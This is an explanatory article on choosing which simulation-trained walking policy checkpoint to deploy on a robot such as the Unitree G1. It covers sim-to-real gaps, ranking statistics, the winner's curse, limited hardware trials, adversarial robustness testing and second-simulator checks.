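# Choosing which simulation-trained walking policy to put on a robot: selection after convergence and worst-case transfer

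## How walking policies are trained in simulation and moved to a robot

Many legged robots walk using a small neural network, called a policy, that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, scores them with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in a physics simulator as a widely used way to make such controllers.

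One training run produces hundreds of saved policies, many with nearly the same reward, and someone has to choose which one to load onto the robot. People usually try a few on the robot and keep one that walks well. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) calls this cherry-picking. The alternatives are better simulators, a pessimistic score computed from simulation data, and robot tests planned by statistical rules.

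*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for doing the trial and error in a simulator. The usual algorithms need far more data than a physical robot can supply, and an untrained policy flails, which endangers the robot and anything near it.

### Training a policy for the Unitree G1

The Unitree G1, a humanoid on general sale, is a typical case. It stands about 1.32 m tall, weighs 35 kg and has 29 motorized joints, six of them in each leg, according to *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026). A policy for it usually outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller turns the remaining error into torque:

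torque = K_p × (target angle − actual angle) − K_d × joint speed

The constant K_p sets the joint's stiffness, and K_d sets its damping. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), a laptop ran the policy at 50 Hz while the G1's motor controllers ran at 500 Hz. K_p was 300 for the knee, so a motionless knee 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets 30 newton-metres of torque.

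Training starts from a network with random weights, so the first simulated robots soon fall over. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor. A G1 walking example in RoboVerse's *Unitree RL* uses 8,192 copies. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) used 4,096 to train a G1 to run races on an athletics track. In that paper, each copy moves for 24 time steps of 0.02 seconds, then the algorithm updates the network and the copies continue with the new one. Each update thus uses about 33 minutes of simulated robot time.

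This work, like most of the field, updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each action, PPO compares the reward that followed with the reward predicted by a second network, the critic. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. It also limits the size of each change so that one lucky batch doesn't ruin a gait that already works. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, ran 5,000 of these updates for a four-legged Unitree robot in about three hours on a single graphics card.

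The reward is a weighted sum of terms, each measuring something the engineer wants or wants to avoid. zeulewan's *Parameter Tuning Guide*, a personal guide to Unitree's training settings, lists weights of +1.0 for following the commanded speed, +0.15 for staying up, −5.0 for tilting and −5.0 for joints close to their limits. The tilt term is usually the squared sine of the angle, so a lean of 10 degrees subtracts 0.15 and cancels the bonus for staying up. Khor and Weng score the G1 on six terms, which are an upright torso, slow torso rotation, joints away from their extremes, moderate joint speeds, small hip angles and a bonus for staying alive. Because only the total counts, two policies can earn the same reward in different ways, one by leaning less and the other by moving its joints more gently.

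During training, the program saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals. RoboVerse's software numbers each checkpoint file by the update after which it was saved. Khor and Weng trained their G1 policies for up to 20,000 updates, and saving every fiftieth update would produce 400 checkpoints from a run of that length. The average reward climbs early and then levels off, fluctuating within a band, so a large share of the checkpoints look about equally good.

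Training with different random seeds produces more candidate policies. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so it determines the network's initial weights and the later random draws. Khor and Weng ran the same program twice, with seeds 1 and 50. In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018), a simulated two-legged runner learned to hop on both legs, run on one leg while dragging the other, or run normally, depending on the initial network. Some of these gaits tolerated changes in the environment better than others.

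The trained policy runs on the robot with its weights fixed, using real sensors instead of simulated ones. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking* (2026), a G1 running a checkpoint straight from the simulator walked, crouched and danced, and kept its balance while people pushed and dragged it. It could also squat on a soft mattress, a surface it hadn't trained on, but would have needed dedicated training to walk there stably.

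### Where the simulator departs from the machine

The real robot and the simulated one run the same network, so any difference in how they walk (the sim-to-real gap) comes from the body, the sensors and the ground.

Motors account for much of the gap between simulation and the robot. A simulator commonly treats a motor as a near-perfect source of torque, while a real one responds late, runs into limits and loses force to friction in its gears. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch on the miniPi, a small legged robot with 12 motors. They trained two policies with the same reward and settings, changing only the motor model. One policy was trained with the simulator's default values for rotor inertia, friction and damping, and the other with values fitted to recorded motion.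 Each policy then walked on the robot ten times for seven seconds. With the policy trained on the default motor model, the robot covered 1.12 m on average and veered 109 degrees off its heading, compared with 1.64 m and 27 degrees for the fitted model. The difference is large, but they trained only one policy per motor model, so the ten runs can't show how much of it came from the motor model and how much from the random seed.

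Motor heating is difficult to simulate, so Inami and colleagues left temperature out of both the reward and the policy's inputs. Before they added cooling plates and a temperature-based speed limit, the G1's protection system shut down the motors after about 50 m of running, and the robot fell.

Contact with the ground is another weak point of simulators. Frey and colleagues list soft terrain and feet tangled in vegetation among the situations that simulators still cannot reproduce. Even on a hard floor, a simulated robot can move like the real one while pressing on the floor with quite different force. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot rock back and forth with one foot on a force plate. The simulated and real rocking speeds agreed to within 5% under every leg model they tried. But with the ordinary model,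 the simulated force under the foot was off by 27.1 newtons. A model that properly accounted for the motors' inertia and damping cut the error to about 10 newtons.

Delay and sensing errors tend to be smaller, and easier to fix once measured. Hong and colleagues found a 3-millisecond lag between command and torque, and built it into the simulator. *InterMimicGen* (2026) added a constant 1 degree to the pitch reading of a G1's inertial sensor to cancel a calibration error in that particular robot. The simulator supplies the exact speed of the G1's pelvis, but the robot has no direct sensor for it and can only estimate it. Khor and Weng dropped the terms that depend on this speed from the reward they computed on hardware.

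Training can worsen the effect of modelling errors because it reinforces any movement that scores well in the simulator, including movements that work only because of errors in the simulated physics. In early experiments for *The Open Ant* (2026), a legged research robot, training produced rapid, jerky leg motions that moved the robot forward in simulation but not on a real floor.

### Domain randomization and system identification

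One of the two standard ways to narrow the gap is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings during training so that the policy has to cope with slightly different robots and floors. For the G1, *HuMBLE* (2026) draws the static friction under the feet from 0.6 to 1.3, scales the mass of each body part by 0.9 to 1.15, and shifts the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 cm. The resulting gait is a compromise, which Frey and colleagues describe as an average solution that fits no particular robot. The real robot may also fall outside the chosen ranges. Finally, the method can vary only what the simulator represents. Cha and colleagues point out that simplified motor models leave out effects such as the way friction changes with speed, so no choice of range will cover them.

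In system identification, engineers record how the real robot responds to known commands, then adjust the simulator's parameters until it reproduces the recording. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) fits 60 parameters of the Booster K1 humanoid this way, including torque lag, joint friction and rotor inertia. On movements not used in the fitting, the prediction loss was 14.4% lower than with the unadjusted model, but most of the error remained.

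Hong and colleagues compared the two methods on their four-legged robot as it walked in circles, with five laps for each variant. They measured how much its forward and turning speeds differed from the simulated ones, as a percentage of the commanded speeds. The ordinary model with mild randomization gave a gap of 17.3%. Much heavier randomization of the legs' mass and inertia raised the gap to 21.5%, whereas using measured inertia and damping with mild randomization lowered it to 9.9%. They recommend fitting the simulator first, then randomizing only to cover the remaining uncertainty. They tested one robot and one kind of modelling error, and a smaller gap means that the simulator predicted the walking more accurately, not necessarily that the robot walked better.

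### State distributions, reward and risk

A state s is a snapshot of the robot, including its joint angles, joint speeds and torso tilt. The next state depends on the current state, the policy's action and the physics of the simulator or the real world. A policy's state distribution is the share of time it spends in each state over a long run. Khor and Weng call this distribution q in the simulator and p on the robot. For the same policy, p differs from q because the physics differs, and each checkpoint has its own p and q.

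A performance measure ψ gives each state a number. The policy's performance on the robot is the average of ψ over the states it visits there:

E_p[ψ] = Σ ψ(s) p(s), summed over all states s

Replacing p with q gives performance in the simulator. If ψ is the reward for a single step, the average is the expected reward. If ψ is 1 in a failed state and 0 everywhere else, the average is the probability of finding the robot in a failed state, or the risk. An invented example with only three states shows how differently the two measures can react to the same gap:

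| State | ψ as reward | ψ as failure | q (simulator) | p (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Leaning | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Fallen | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The expected reward falls by about 7%, from 0.945 in the simulator to 0.875 on the robot, and the risk rises from 1% to 5%. Simulated steps take little compute, so anyone can estimate q closely by running the policy for long enough, but estimating p requires a robot.

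### Comparing two rankings

Choosing a checkpoint does not require an accurate forecast of its reward on the robot. It is enough that the simulator puts the candidates in the right order. The common measure of agreement between two orderings is Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. With n items and no ties, it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

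Suppose five policies rank A, B, C, D, E on the robot, from best to worst, and B, A, C, D, E in the simulator. Two policies are each off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the simulator had swapped A and E instead, Σd² would be 32 and the coefficient −0.6. One of Khor and Weng's test groups has only five items. Five items have 120 possible orders, of which five score 0.9 or higher, so a random order would score that high about 4% of the time.

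The coefficient also gives every rank equal weight. Swapping A and B gives the same 0.9 as swapping D and E, but only the first swap harms someone who wants just the best policy, because it puts the second-best on the robot.

### What a wrong choice costs

A second-best policy may be good enough, but one that looked fine in the simulator and is bad on hardware tends to make the robot fall. Inami and colleagues avoided extensive comparisons on their G1 partly because a fall could damage it. Such damage can also cause problems later. In their 400 m semifinal, the robot drifted across its lane and fell about five seconds after the start. The fault appeared to be in the lane detection, not the running policy. A fall in practice that morning may have bent the camera mount, though the team could not verify this.

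People nearby are at risk too. The G1 is a light humanoid, but TOCABI, the robot that Cha and colleagues work with, is 1.80 m tall and weighs 100 kg. Frey and colleagues list certifying that a walking policy is safe as an open problem, so laboratories still need to take precautions. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* checked every motion in simulation first and still kept its G1 attached to an overhead gantry while the robot moved.

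## Why picking a policy after training converges is unreliable

In Khor and Weng's G1 training run with seed 50, the average reward rises steadily, peaks around update 3,000, dips slightly, recovers and then fluctuates within a band until training ends at update 20,000. Saving a checkpoint every 50 updates would produce 400 checkpoints, 340 of them after the peak. In their run with seed 1, the reward plateaus only temporarily. They attribute the change in the second half of that run to loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn during long training. The last checkpoint is therefore not necessarily the best-trained one.

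Engineers usually count training as successful once the reward levels off at a high value. Most research on transfer to real robots focuses on training before that point, using domain randomization, more accurate simulators or disturbances designed to make the policy fail. Khor and Weng point out that with any of these methods, the reward still fluctuates within a band at the end of training, and someone still has to pick a checkpoint from that period.

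Better training could make the choice matter less by producing candidates that all work. Cha and colleagues trained policies with three methods, using three seeds for each, then had their humanoid walk at 0.4 m/s on a soft gym mat with extra weight on its body. The policies trained with ordinary domain randomization collapsed with every seed. Those trained with ERFI, which applies random forces during training, did well or badly depending on the seed. The team's own method followed the commanded speed steadily with all three. But three seeds are few, and the test compared separate training runs, not checkpoints within a run.

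### Neighbouring checkpoints in a balance task

*A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on checkpoints within a run. The researchers trained a policy for 400,000 iterations in the Isaac Sim simulator to make a G1 robot stand on one leg, and saved hundreds of checkpoints. They then ran every checkpoint in a second simulator, MuJoCo, as a sim-to-sim test. Each checkpoint attempted 90 motions, ten times each, with different random sensor noise. An attempt succeeded only if the robot stayed on one foot for about 3.3 seconds without hopping, touching down with the other foot or falling, and kept close to the prescribed motion.

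The training reward levelled off and had essentially no correlation with the success rate in MuJoCo. The success rate varied widely between neighbouring checkpoints, and the best checkpoint, at step 262,000, was neither the last nor the one with the highest reward. Measurement noise can hardly explain such wide variation, because a success rate based on 900 independent attempts has a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points.

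These results come from one training run on one task, balancing on one leg, which leaves less room for error than walking. The G1's foot extends less than 3 cm to either side of its centre line, so a slightly worse policy can turn many successes into failures. Zhou and colleagues measured success in simulation, and the chosen checkpoint was the only one they ran on a real G1, where it kept its balance in a range of poses. Their results show that training reward is a poor guide to performance in a second simulator, but they don't show how well performance in that simulator predicts performance on the robot.

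Policies that learn by copying recorded demonstrations have a similar problem. Engineers often judge them by validation loss, which measures how far a policy's predicted actions lie from recorded actions it did not train on. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, ranked 12 checkpoints per training run on eight simulated object-handling tasks. The ranking by validation loss correlated moderately with task success when the recordings were demonstrations (0.52 on average), but not when they were successful runs by a policy (−0.10). Their own score, which requires recordings of successful runs, ignores small deviations and gives less weight to whatever follows a large one. Its correlations were 0.83 and 0.79.

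### Equal reward, unequal robustness

Two policies can earn the same reward even though one is much closer to falling. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured this in 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, produced by three algorithms (one of them PPO) with 20 seeds each and ten checkpoints per seed. For each policy, they made 1,000 versions, each by applying a single training update to the original weights, and recorded every version's total reward over 1,000 time steps.

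Policies with similar average reward differed greatly in how much the reward varied between versions produced by single updates. For some policies, up to about 10% of these updates cut the reward to less than half its most common value. On a simulated two-legged walker, the failing versions walked just like the successful ones until a sudden misstep. Two policies for a one-legged hopper had similar reward, but one moved in an upright, steady gait and the other in a curved gait that was sometimes faster but more likely to fail.

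Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give a mathematical reason why tiny changes to a network's weights can affect performance so much. Suppose two almost identical states of the robot drift apart exponentially at a rate λ per time step, and training discounts future reward by a factor γ per step. If λ is greater than −ln γ, performance can be so jagged as a function of the weights that it has no well-defined slope. For γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.01 per step. At 50 steps per second, λ exceeds this threshold if small differences double in less than 1.4 seconds.

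Above the threshold, the proof guarantees only that performance changes by at most a multiple of (change in weights)^p, with p = −ln γ / λ. At twice the threshold, p is ½, so a weight change 100 times smaller lowers the limit only tenfold. This limit is a worst case, not a forecast for any particular robot. A gait that damps small disturbances has a negative λ and stays well below the threshold. But the result suggests that some of the fluctuation in a training curve reflects real changes in performance and would remain even if the program measured every reward perfectly.

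Training can sometimes reduce this sensitivity. *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) measured how much the total reward of PPO policies varied after one further update. On the two-legged walker, the standard deviation was 799. Penalizing predictions with high kurtosis, a statistic that rises when extreme outcomes are common, reduced it to 196, and the policies earned about as much reward as before. The same penalty reduced the standard deviation from 234 to 58 on the hopper but raised it from 265 to 413 on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner.

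Rahn and colleagues suggest that sensitive policies may also cause trouble on real robots, and advise against simply deploying the policy from the end of a run. This is a reasonable guess, since a gait on the edge of falling should be vulnerable to unexpected friction as well as to changed weights, but neither they nor Jabs and colleagues used a robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some support from robot arms. Some of its policies for putting a peg in a hole had learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which worked in the simulator but needed timing too precise for the hardware. The researchers trained several seeds and kept the policy that succeeded most often with random noise added to its actions. Success under noise correlated well with success on the real robot.

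### Small differences disappear in the simulation error

Even without such hidden fragility, the simulator would have trouble ranking policies on a plateau, because they differ too little. Let r be a checkpoint's real performance and v its simulated performance, and suppose that

v = r + e

where e is the simulation error for that checkpoint and is independent of r. Write s for the standard deviation of r across the candidates and g for that of e. The covariance of v and r is then s², and the standard deviation of v is √(s² + g²). Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives

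correlation = s / √(s² + g²)

Two invented cases, with g set to 1 in both, show what happens as the candidates become more alike:

| Candidates | s | g | Correlation | Random pair in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from the whole run | 10 | 1 | 0.995 | 97% |
| Checkpoints from the plateau | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 59% |

The last column assumes that r and e follow normal distributions. The simulator is equally accurate in both rows. It easily separates a policy that falls at once from one that walks, but it is little better than chance at ranking two policies that both walk.

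A high correlation over a whole training run is therefore weak evidence of a correlation within the plateau. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that as a robot arm's policy trained, its real success rate generally rose with its simulated one. The researchers took this as support for choosing a checkpoint after simulated success converged. The result is reasonable evidence that a converged policy beats an early one, but it doesn't show which converged policy is best.

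The drop in correlation depends on the ratio of s to g, and g may shrink too. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints matters, because an error they share doesn't change their ranking. Neighbouring checkpoints usually have similar weights, so they may share much of their error. But the sharp swings in the one-leg experiment suggest that neighbouring checkpoints can behave quite differently.

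Assuming that r and e are independent may overstate how well simulated performance predicts real performance. Training exploits faulty physics, so the policies whose performance the simulator overestimates most can also be the worst on the robot. If the covariance between r and e is below −s², simulated and real performance are negatively correlated. Khor and Weng found a negative correlation between training reward and real ranking for their G1 policies, though a small sample can produce one by chance.

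Errors can also favour some policies and penalize others. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), another study of robot arms, several methods produced policies that did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably. The policies that transferred best often had lower success rates in simulation than on the robot, because the researchers had heavily randomized the simulated conditions. Ranking policies by simulated success would have underrated them.

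### The top score overrates the winner

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score adds another error, because the highest score tends to be an overestimate. If 100 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value on average. The excess is about 1.5 standard errors with 10 checkpoints and 3.2 with 1,000. If the true reward is 20 and the standard error is 0.4, the highest-scoring of the 100 checkpoints will appear to earn about 21, even though it is no better than the others.

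When the checkpoints do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for this share, derived for language models that repeatedly test changes to themselves. It credits the underlying idea, the optimizer's curse, to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006). In the notation used here, the real share is s² / (s² + g²), or about 8% for the plateau in the table above. The best-looking of 100 checkpoints would seem 2.6 units better than average but would really be only 0.2 better. The checkpoint that performs best on the robot would be about 0.75 better than average, so picking the best-looking one loses most of the possible gain.

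Part of the error arises because simulated episodes differ at random, so the winning checkpoint may have had an easy set. This part is easy to remove, because running the winner again on fresh episodes gives an unbiased estimate of its simulated performance. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that handle cables, selected checkpoints on the same trials it used to report success rates, and warns that the figures are optimistic. If ten checkpoints each had a true success rate of 50% and were tested on 64 trials, the best would show a rate of nearly 60% on average. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their checkpoint on one set of 90 motions and reporting its success on another.

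Testing checkpoints on new simulated episodes doesn't correct for the gap between simulator and robot, because every episode uses the same faulty physics. A checkpoint that ranked first because of an error in the motor model will rank first again.

The same bias arises during training, which is itself a search for the highest score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimization bias. Suppose that training uses n randomly drawn sets of simulator parameters, such as friction and mass. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be the average total reward over those n draws for a policy with weights θ, and J(θ) the average over all the parameters that could have come up. The bias is

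E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where both maxima run over all possible weights θ. It is never negative. Whatever the draws, the highest average score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is truly best, and that policy's score is correct on average.

For example, suppose half of all floors are slippery and half are grippy. A careful gait scores 1 on slippery floors and 0 on grippy ones, and a brisk gait does the opposite, so both truly average 0.5. Someone who trains on a single floor will always find a gait that scores 1 there, which overstates its true average by 0.5. With two random floors, the best score is 1 if they are alike and 0.5 if they differ, so it averages 0.75 and the bias halves to 0.25.

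Muratore and colleagues proved that more draws never increase the bias on average. They used an estimate of the bias to decide when to stop training, and tested the resulting policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. When a G1 run randomizes thousands of simulated robots, the bias from too few draws should be fairly small. But the definition of the bias assumes that the real world is one of the possible draws, and more draws cannot make up for an effect the simulator leaves out.

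### What the reward leaves out

The operator may also want things that the reward does not measure. Khor and Weng name this mismatch as one reason for cherry-picking, but their method takes the reward as given.

*FastTD3* (2025), which presents a fast training algorithm of the same name, gives an example on the G1. One reward function produced a natural walk with PPO, but with FastTD3 it produced abrupt arm movements that made the policy unfit for a robot. Stronger penalties fixed this for FastTD3, but PPO trained with those penalties learned to walk too slowly to be useful. The researchers suspect that engineers have tuned the usual reward functions for PPO. If so, a high score on those functions indicates good walking only when the policy has the kind of gait that PPO tends to find.

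The correlation formula also covers this case. Suppose the operator wants the sum of two independent parts with equal spread, and the reward measures only one of them. Even with a perfect simulator, the correlation between the reward and that sum would be only 1/√2, or about 0.71. On the plateau from the table, with s = 0.3 for the part that the reward measures, the correlation drops from 0.29 to 0.20. To get above 0.71, the engineer would have to add the missing part to the score, which requires knowing what it is. Motor heat, which Inami and colleagues left out of their reward for the running G1, is easy to identify after the robot has overheated, but it is harder to write a formula for a gait that merely looks wrong.

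### Why a few robot trials do not settle it

A trial on the robot avoids the simulator's errors because the physics is real, and the operator can watch for anything that matters, including what the reward leaves out. But people can run only a few trials, so the results depend a lot on luck.

Take a policy that fails 20% of the time, which is far too often for a machine that can break when it falls. It passes five trials in a row with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Now suppose that an engineer tests ten such policies and keeps one that passes all five. The probability that at least one passes is

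1 − (1 − 0.33)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98

The engineer will almost certainly end up with a policy that has a perfect record but fails one time in five. This is the winner's curse again, except that the luck is now in the robot trials rather than the simulator. Five successes out of five are weak evidence even when only one policy is tested, since a policy that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of achieving them. Testing many policies requires a stricter standard, and statisticians have corrections for multiple comparisons.

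The trials improve the choice, but not by enough to make it reliable. Suppose one of the ten policies fails 2% of the time and the other nine fail 20% of the time. Picking at random finds the good one 10% of the time. Trying them in random order and keeping the first to pass five trials raises this to about 27%, so the engineer still ends up with one of the worse policies almost three times out of four.

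Repeated tests of real robots vary as much as this arithmetic suggests. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four kinds of policy on a low-cost robot arm. In twelve cases the researchers tested the same checkpoint twice on the same ten object placements, and they report that a checkpoint does not score the same twice. Four training seeds differed no more than chance would explain for one kind of policy, but differed by more than that for another. Ten trials are seldom enough to tell a real difference from chance, because two checkpoints that each succeed half the time will differ by two or more successes out of ten in about half of all comparisons.

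Performance differences between controllers for walking robots have the same mixture of causes. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early study of four-legged robots trained in simulation, trained 100 controllers for each experiment, with different seeds and training settings. It found large differences in performance on the real robot and attributed them to randomness in training, randomness in the real world and differences in how robust the controllers were. Only robustness is a reason to prefer one controller for every future run, but the results of a few trials also reflect chance.

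A team may not be able to run even a handful of tests on a real robot. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How to Better Train VLAs*, report on REAL-I, a competition in which teams trained humanoid robots to handle bottles, parcels and metal parts. Each team had only a few chances a day to test on a real robot, and each test took time for setup, resetting the objects and dealing with hardware faults. One team, RCL-Lab, could not run its own robot tests and submitted the last checkpoint from each training run. Another, NUS-CLEAR, chose the checkpoint that best predicted the actions in recordings held back from training. NUS-CLEAR finished first with 71.0 points out of 100 and RCL-Lab second with 69.1, but they also used different models and training data, so the result doesn't show which rule was better. Wang, Chen and colleagues call choosing the best checkpoint for a real robot an open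 problem.

A laboratory with its own G1 can test more policies, but not all of them. Five trials for each of the 340 checkpoints after the early peak would total 1,700 trials, or about 57 hours of robot time at two minutes per trial, including the reset. Even then, about a third of the policies with a 20% failure rate would pass all five trials.

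## The case for ranking policies with better simulation

A simulator can test every checkpoint thousands of times without breaking a robot. People who want to rank policies this way can accept that training reward is a poor guide once it has plateaued, but argue that the problem is how the policies were tested, not the use of simulation. The reward comes from the same simulator that trained the policies, and it averages over many easy moments in which every converged policy stays upright. A more faithful, more varied or harder simulated test might tell the policies apart.

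Simulation would have to become much more accurate to rank the policies well. In the plateau example, real performance had a spread of s = 0.3 and the simulation error had a spread of g = 1, so the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.29. To raise it to 0.9, g would have to fall nearly sevenfold, to about 0.15. Alternatively, a harder test could spread the candidates further apart, which helps if the policies that do best under hard conditions are also the best in ordinary use.

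Khor and Weng doubt that wider coverage, closer matching and adversarial variation are enough. They argue that these methods can make a policy more robust in general without improving it under the particular conditions a robot meets. All three began as training methods, but an engineer can also use them to test finished checkpoints.

### Randomizing so widely that the choice matters less

With broad enough randomization, every converged policy might work on the real robot. The ranking would be no better, because the candidates would differ even less than before, but a wrong choice would also matter less. In the plateau example, the best of 100 checkpoints was about 0.75 better than average, and halving s would halve that advantage.

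Policies trained with fairly broad randomization can still differ widely on the real robot. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In simulation, they varied friction from 0.5 to 1.5, motor strength from 80% to 120% of its nominal value and command delay up to 20 milliseconds. When they pulled the real robot sideways with 80 to 100 newtons, policies from four training methods stayed up in 18, 11, 8 and 7 of 20 trials. Checkpoints from a single run may differ less, but randomization clearly hadn't made all the policies safe to pick.

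Dao and Fern (2026) note in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* that widening the ranges further lengthens training and can make policies overly cautious. They prefer to correct the simulator.

### Fitting the simulator to a few minutes of walking

Ordinary system identification compares the recorded and simulated motions moment by moment. This works badly for a walking robot, because a tiny difference at the start grows until the two motions are out of sync. Dao and Fern therefore ignore timing and compare how often each joint angle, joint speed and policy action occurs on the robot and in the simulator. The robot's own joint sensors supply all the data, so no motion-capture cameras are necessary.

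They measure the difference with the Wasserstein distance. For a single joint, a program sorts the real and the simulated readings, pairs them in order, and averages the differences. If the real knee angles are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 radians and the simulated ones are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.1. The program averages this over the joints and adds up the results for angles, speeds and actions. A search algorithm then looks for a correction to the simulator that minimizes the total. In the robot experiments, the correction was a small neural network for each joint that added torque according to the joint's recent motion.

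Dao and Fern recorded 64 four-second walks on a Go2, a little over four minutes of data, and continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. In one experiment they tied a spring to a rear leg. The original policy drifted by more than 2 m on some commands and could not walk sideways in one direction. The retrained policy managed every command and drifted by less than half a metre. In another experiment, an unmodified Go2 walked on its hind legs. Its forward drift during a sideways walk fell from 1.2 m to 0.2 m, but its drift while turning in one direction grew from a few centimetres to about 30 cm.

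These results show that a fitted simulator can train a better policy, but Dao and Fern did not test whether it also ranks policies better. They fitted the correction to the states that one policy visits, and say they do not seek accuracy elsewhere. A checkpoint with a different gait visits other states, where the correction could be wrong. Hong and colleagues narrowed the gap on their own four-legged robot by correcting its leg model, but they trained the policies for each task independently. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how the corrected simulator would rank a fixed set of policies either.

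Correcting the wrong simulator parameters can also make policies worse. In a simulated version of the spring experiment, Dao and Fern let the search change only joint friction and rotor inertia, neither of which can imitate a spring. The retrained policies performed far worse than the original.

The method has the most trouble with falls. Dao and Fern tried it on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever they told it to walk backwards. The recordings contained no successful backward steps, the fitted simulator did not reproduce the fall, and retrained policies failed in the same way. Adding the falls to the data doesn't solve this, because a robot can fall in many ways and the search can match a fall by making the simulated robot collapse for an unrelated reason. This is a serious limitation for choosing a checkpoint, because engineers most need to reject the policies that fall.

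### Training an attacker against each policy

Another way to expose fragile policies is to look for the smallest disturbance that makes them fall. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for the four-legged robot ANYmal by training a second neural network, the attacker, to make the walking policy fail. At each moment the attacker chooses pushes, misleading speed commands or errors in the robot's tilt measurements, all within realistic limits. The attacker loses reward for every time step that the robot stays up, and gains some for making the robot tilt, shake or overload its motors. A further penalty keeps the attacks smooth, because real disturbances rarely flip between extremes.

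The attackers found weaknesses that ordinary tests missed. Shi and colleagues first tried four standard push tests on a basic policy in simulation, with forces of up to 100 newtons. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, but an attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each with a joystick, and three made the robot fall.

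One attack also worked on hardware, against a policy that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition. With tilt errors of up to 3 degrees plus misleading commands, the attacker made the simulated robot fall and brought the real one so close to falling that the operators stopped each test. With errors of at most 2 degrees, both robots stayed up. In this case, the simulator correctly predicted that the error limit at which the real robot would start to fall was between 2 and 3 degrees.

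To compare policies, Shi and colleagues trained an attacker for each one and lowered the attacker's force limit until the robot no longer fell. The policy's score is the smallest limit that still caused a fall. A policy trained without random pushes scored worst, one trained with them scored better, and one trained further against an attacker scored best. This order is to be expected from how they trained the three policies, and they checked it only in simulation.

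A policy's ability to survive attacks does not necessarily predict how well it walks without them. After Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy against an attacker, it withstood attacks that had previously toppled it, but its average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. Two policies can therefore score very differently under attack and walk equally well otherwise. The score under attack also depends on the attacker's goal. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an attacker only for lowering the walking reward, it failed to topple the robot, and they found that this goal favours poor speed tracking over falls.

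Scoring hundreds of checkpoints would also require training hundreds of attackers, and any of them could miss its policy's worst weakness. A checkpoint could then look robust only because its attacker was poorly trained. Khor and Weng report that their worst-case score predicted real performance better than direct simulator estimates or other existing approaches.

### Testing in a second simulator

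A sim-to-sim test, like the one Zhou and colleagues ran on their one-leg checkpoints, is simpler. Contact and friction work slightly differently in the second simulator, so a gait that depends on a quirk of the first should do worse there. The test cannot reveal effects that both simulators leave out, such as motor overheating.

*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into NVIDIA's software for training humanoids. It runs the same tests in Isaac Lab, where the policies train, and in MuJoCo, and records how well the robot follows commands, how jerkily its joints move and how often they reach their limits. Zhao and colleagues found that policies which kept exceeding joint limits in Isaac Lab reliably failed in MuJoCo, so a quick check can remove some candidates before any further testing.

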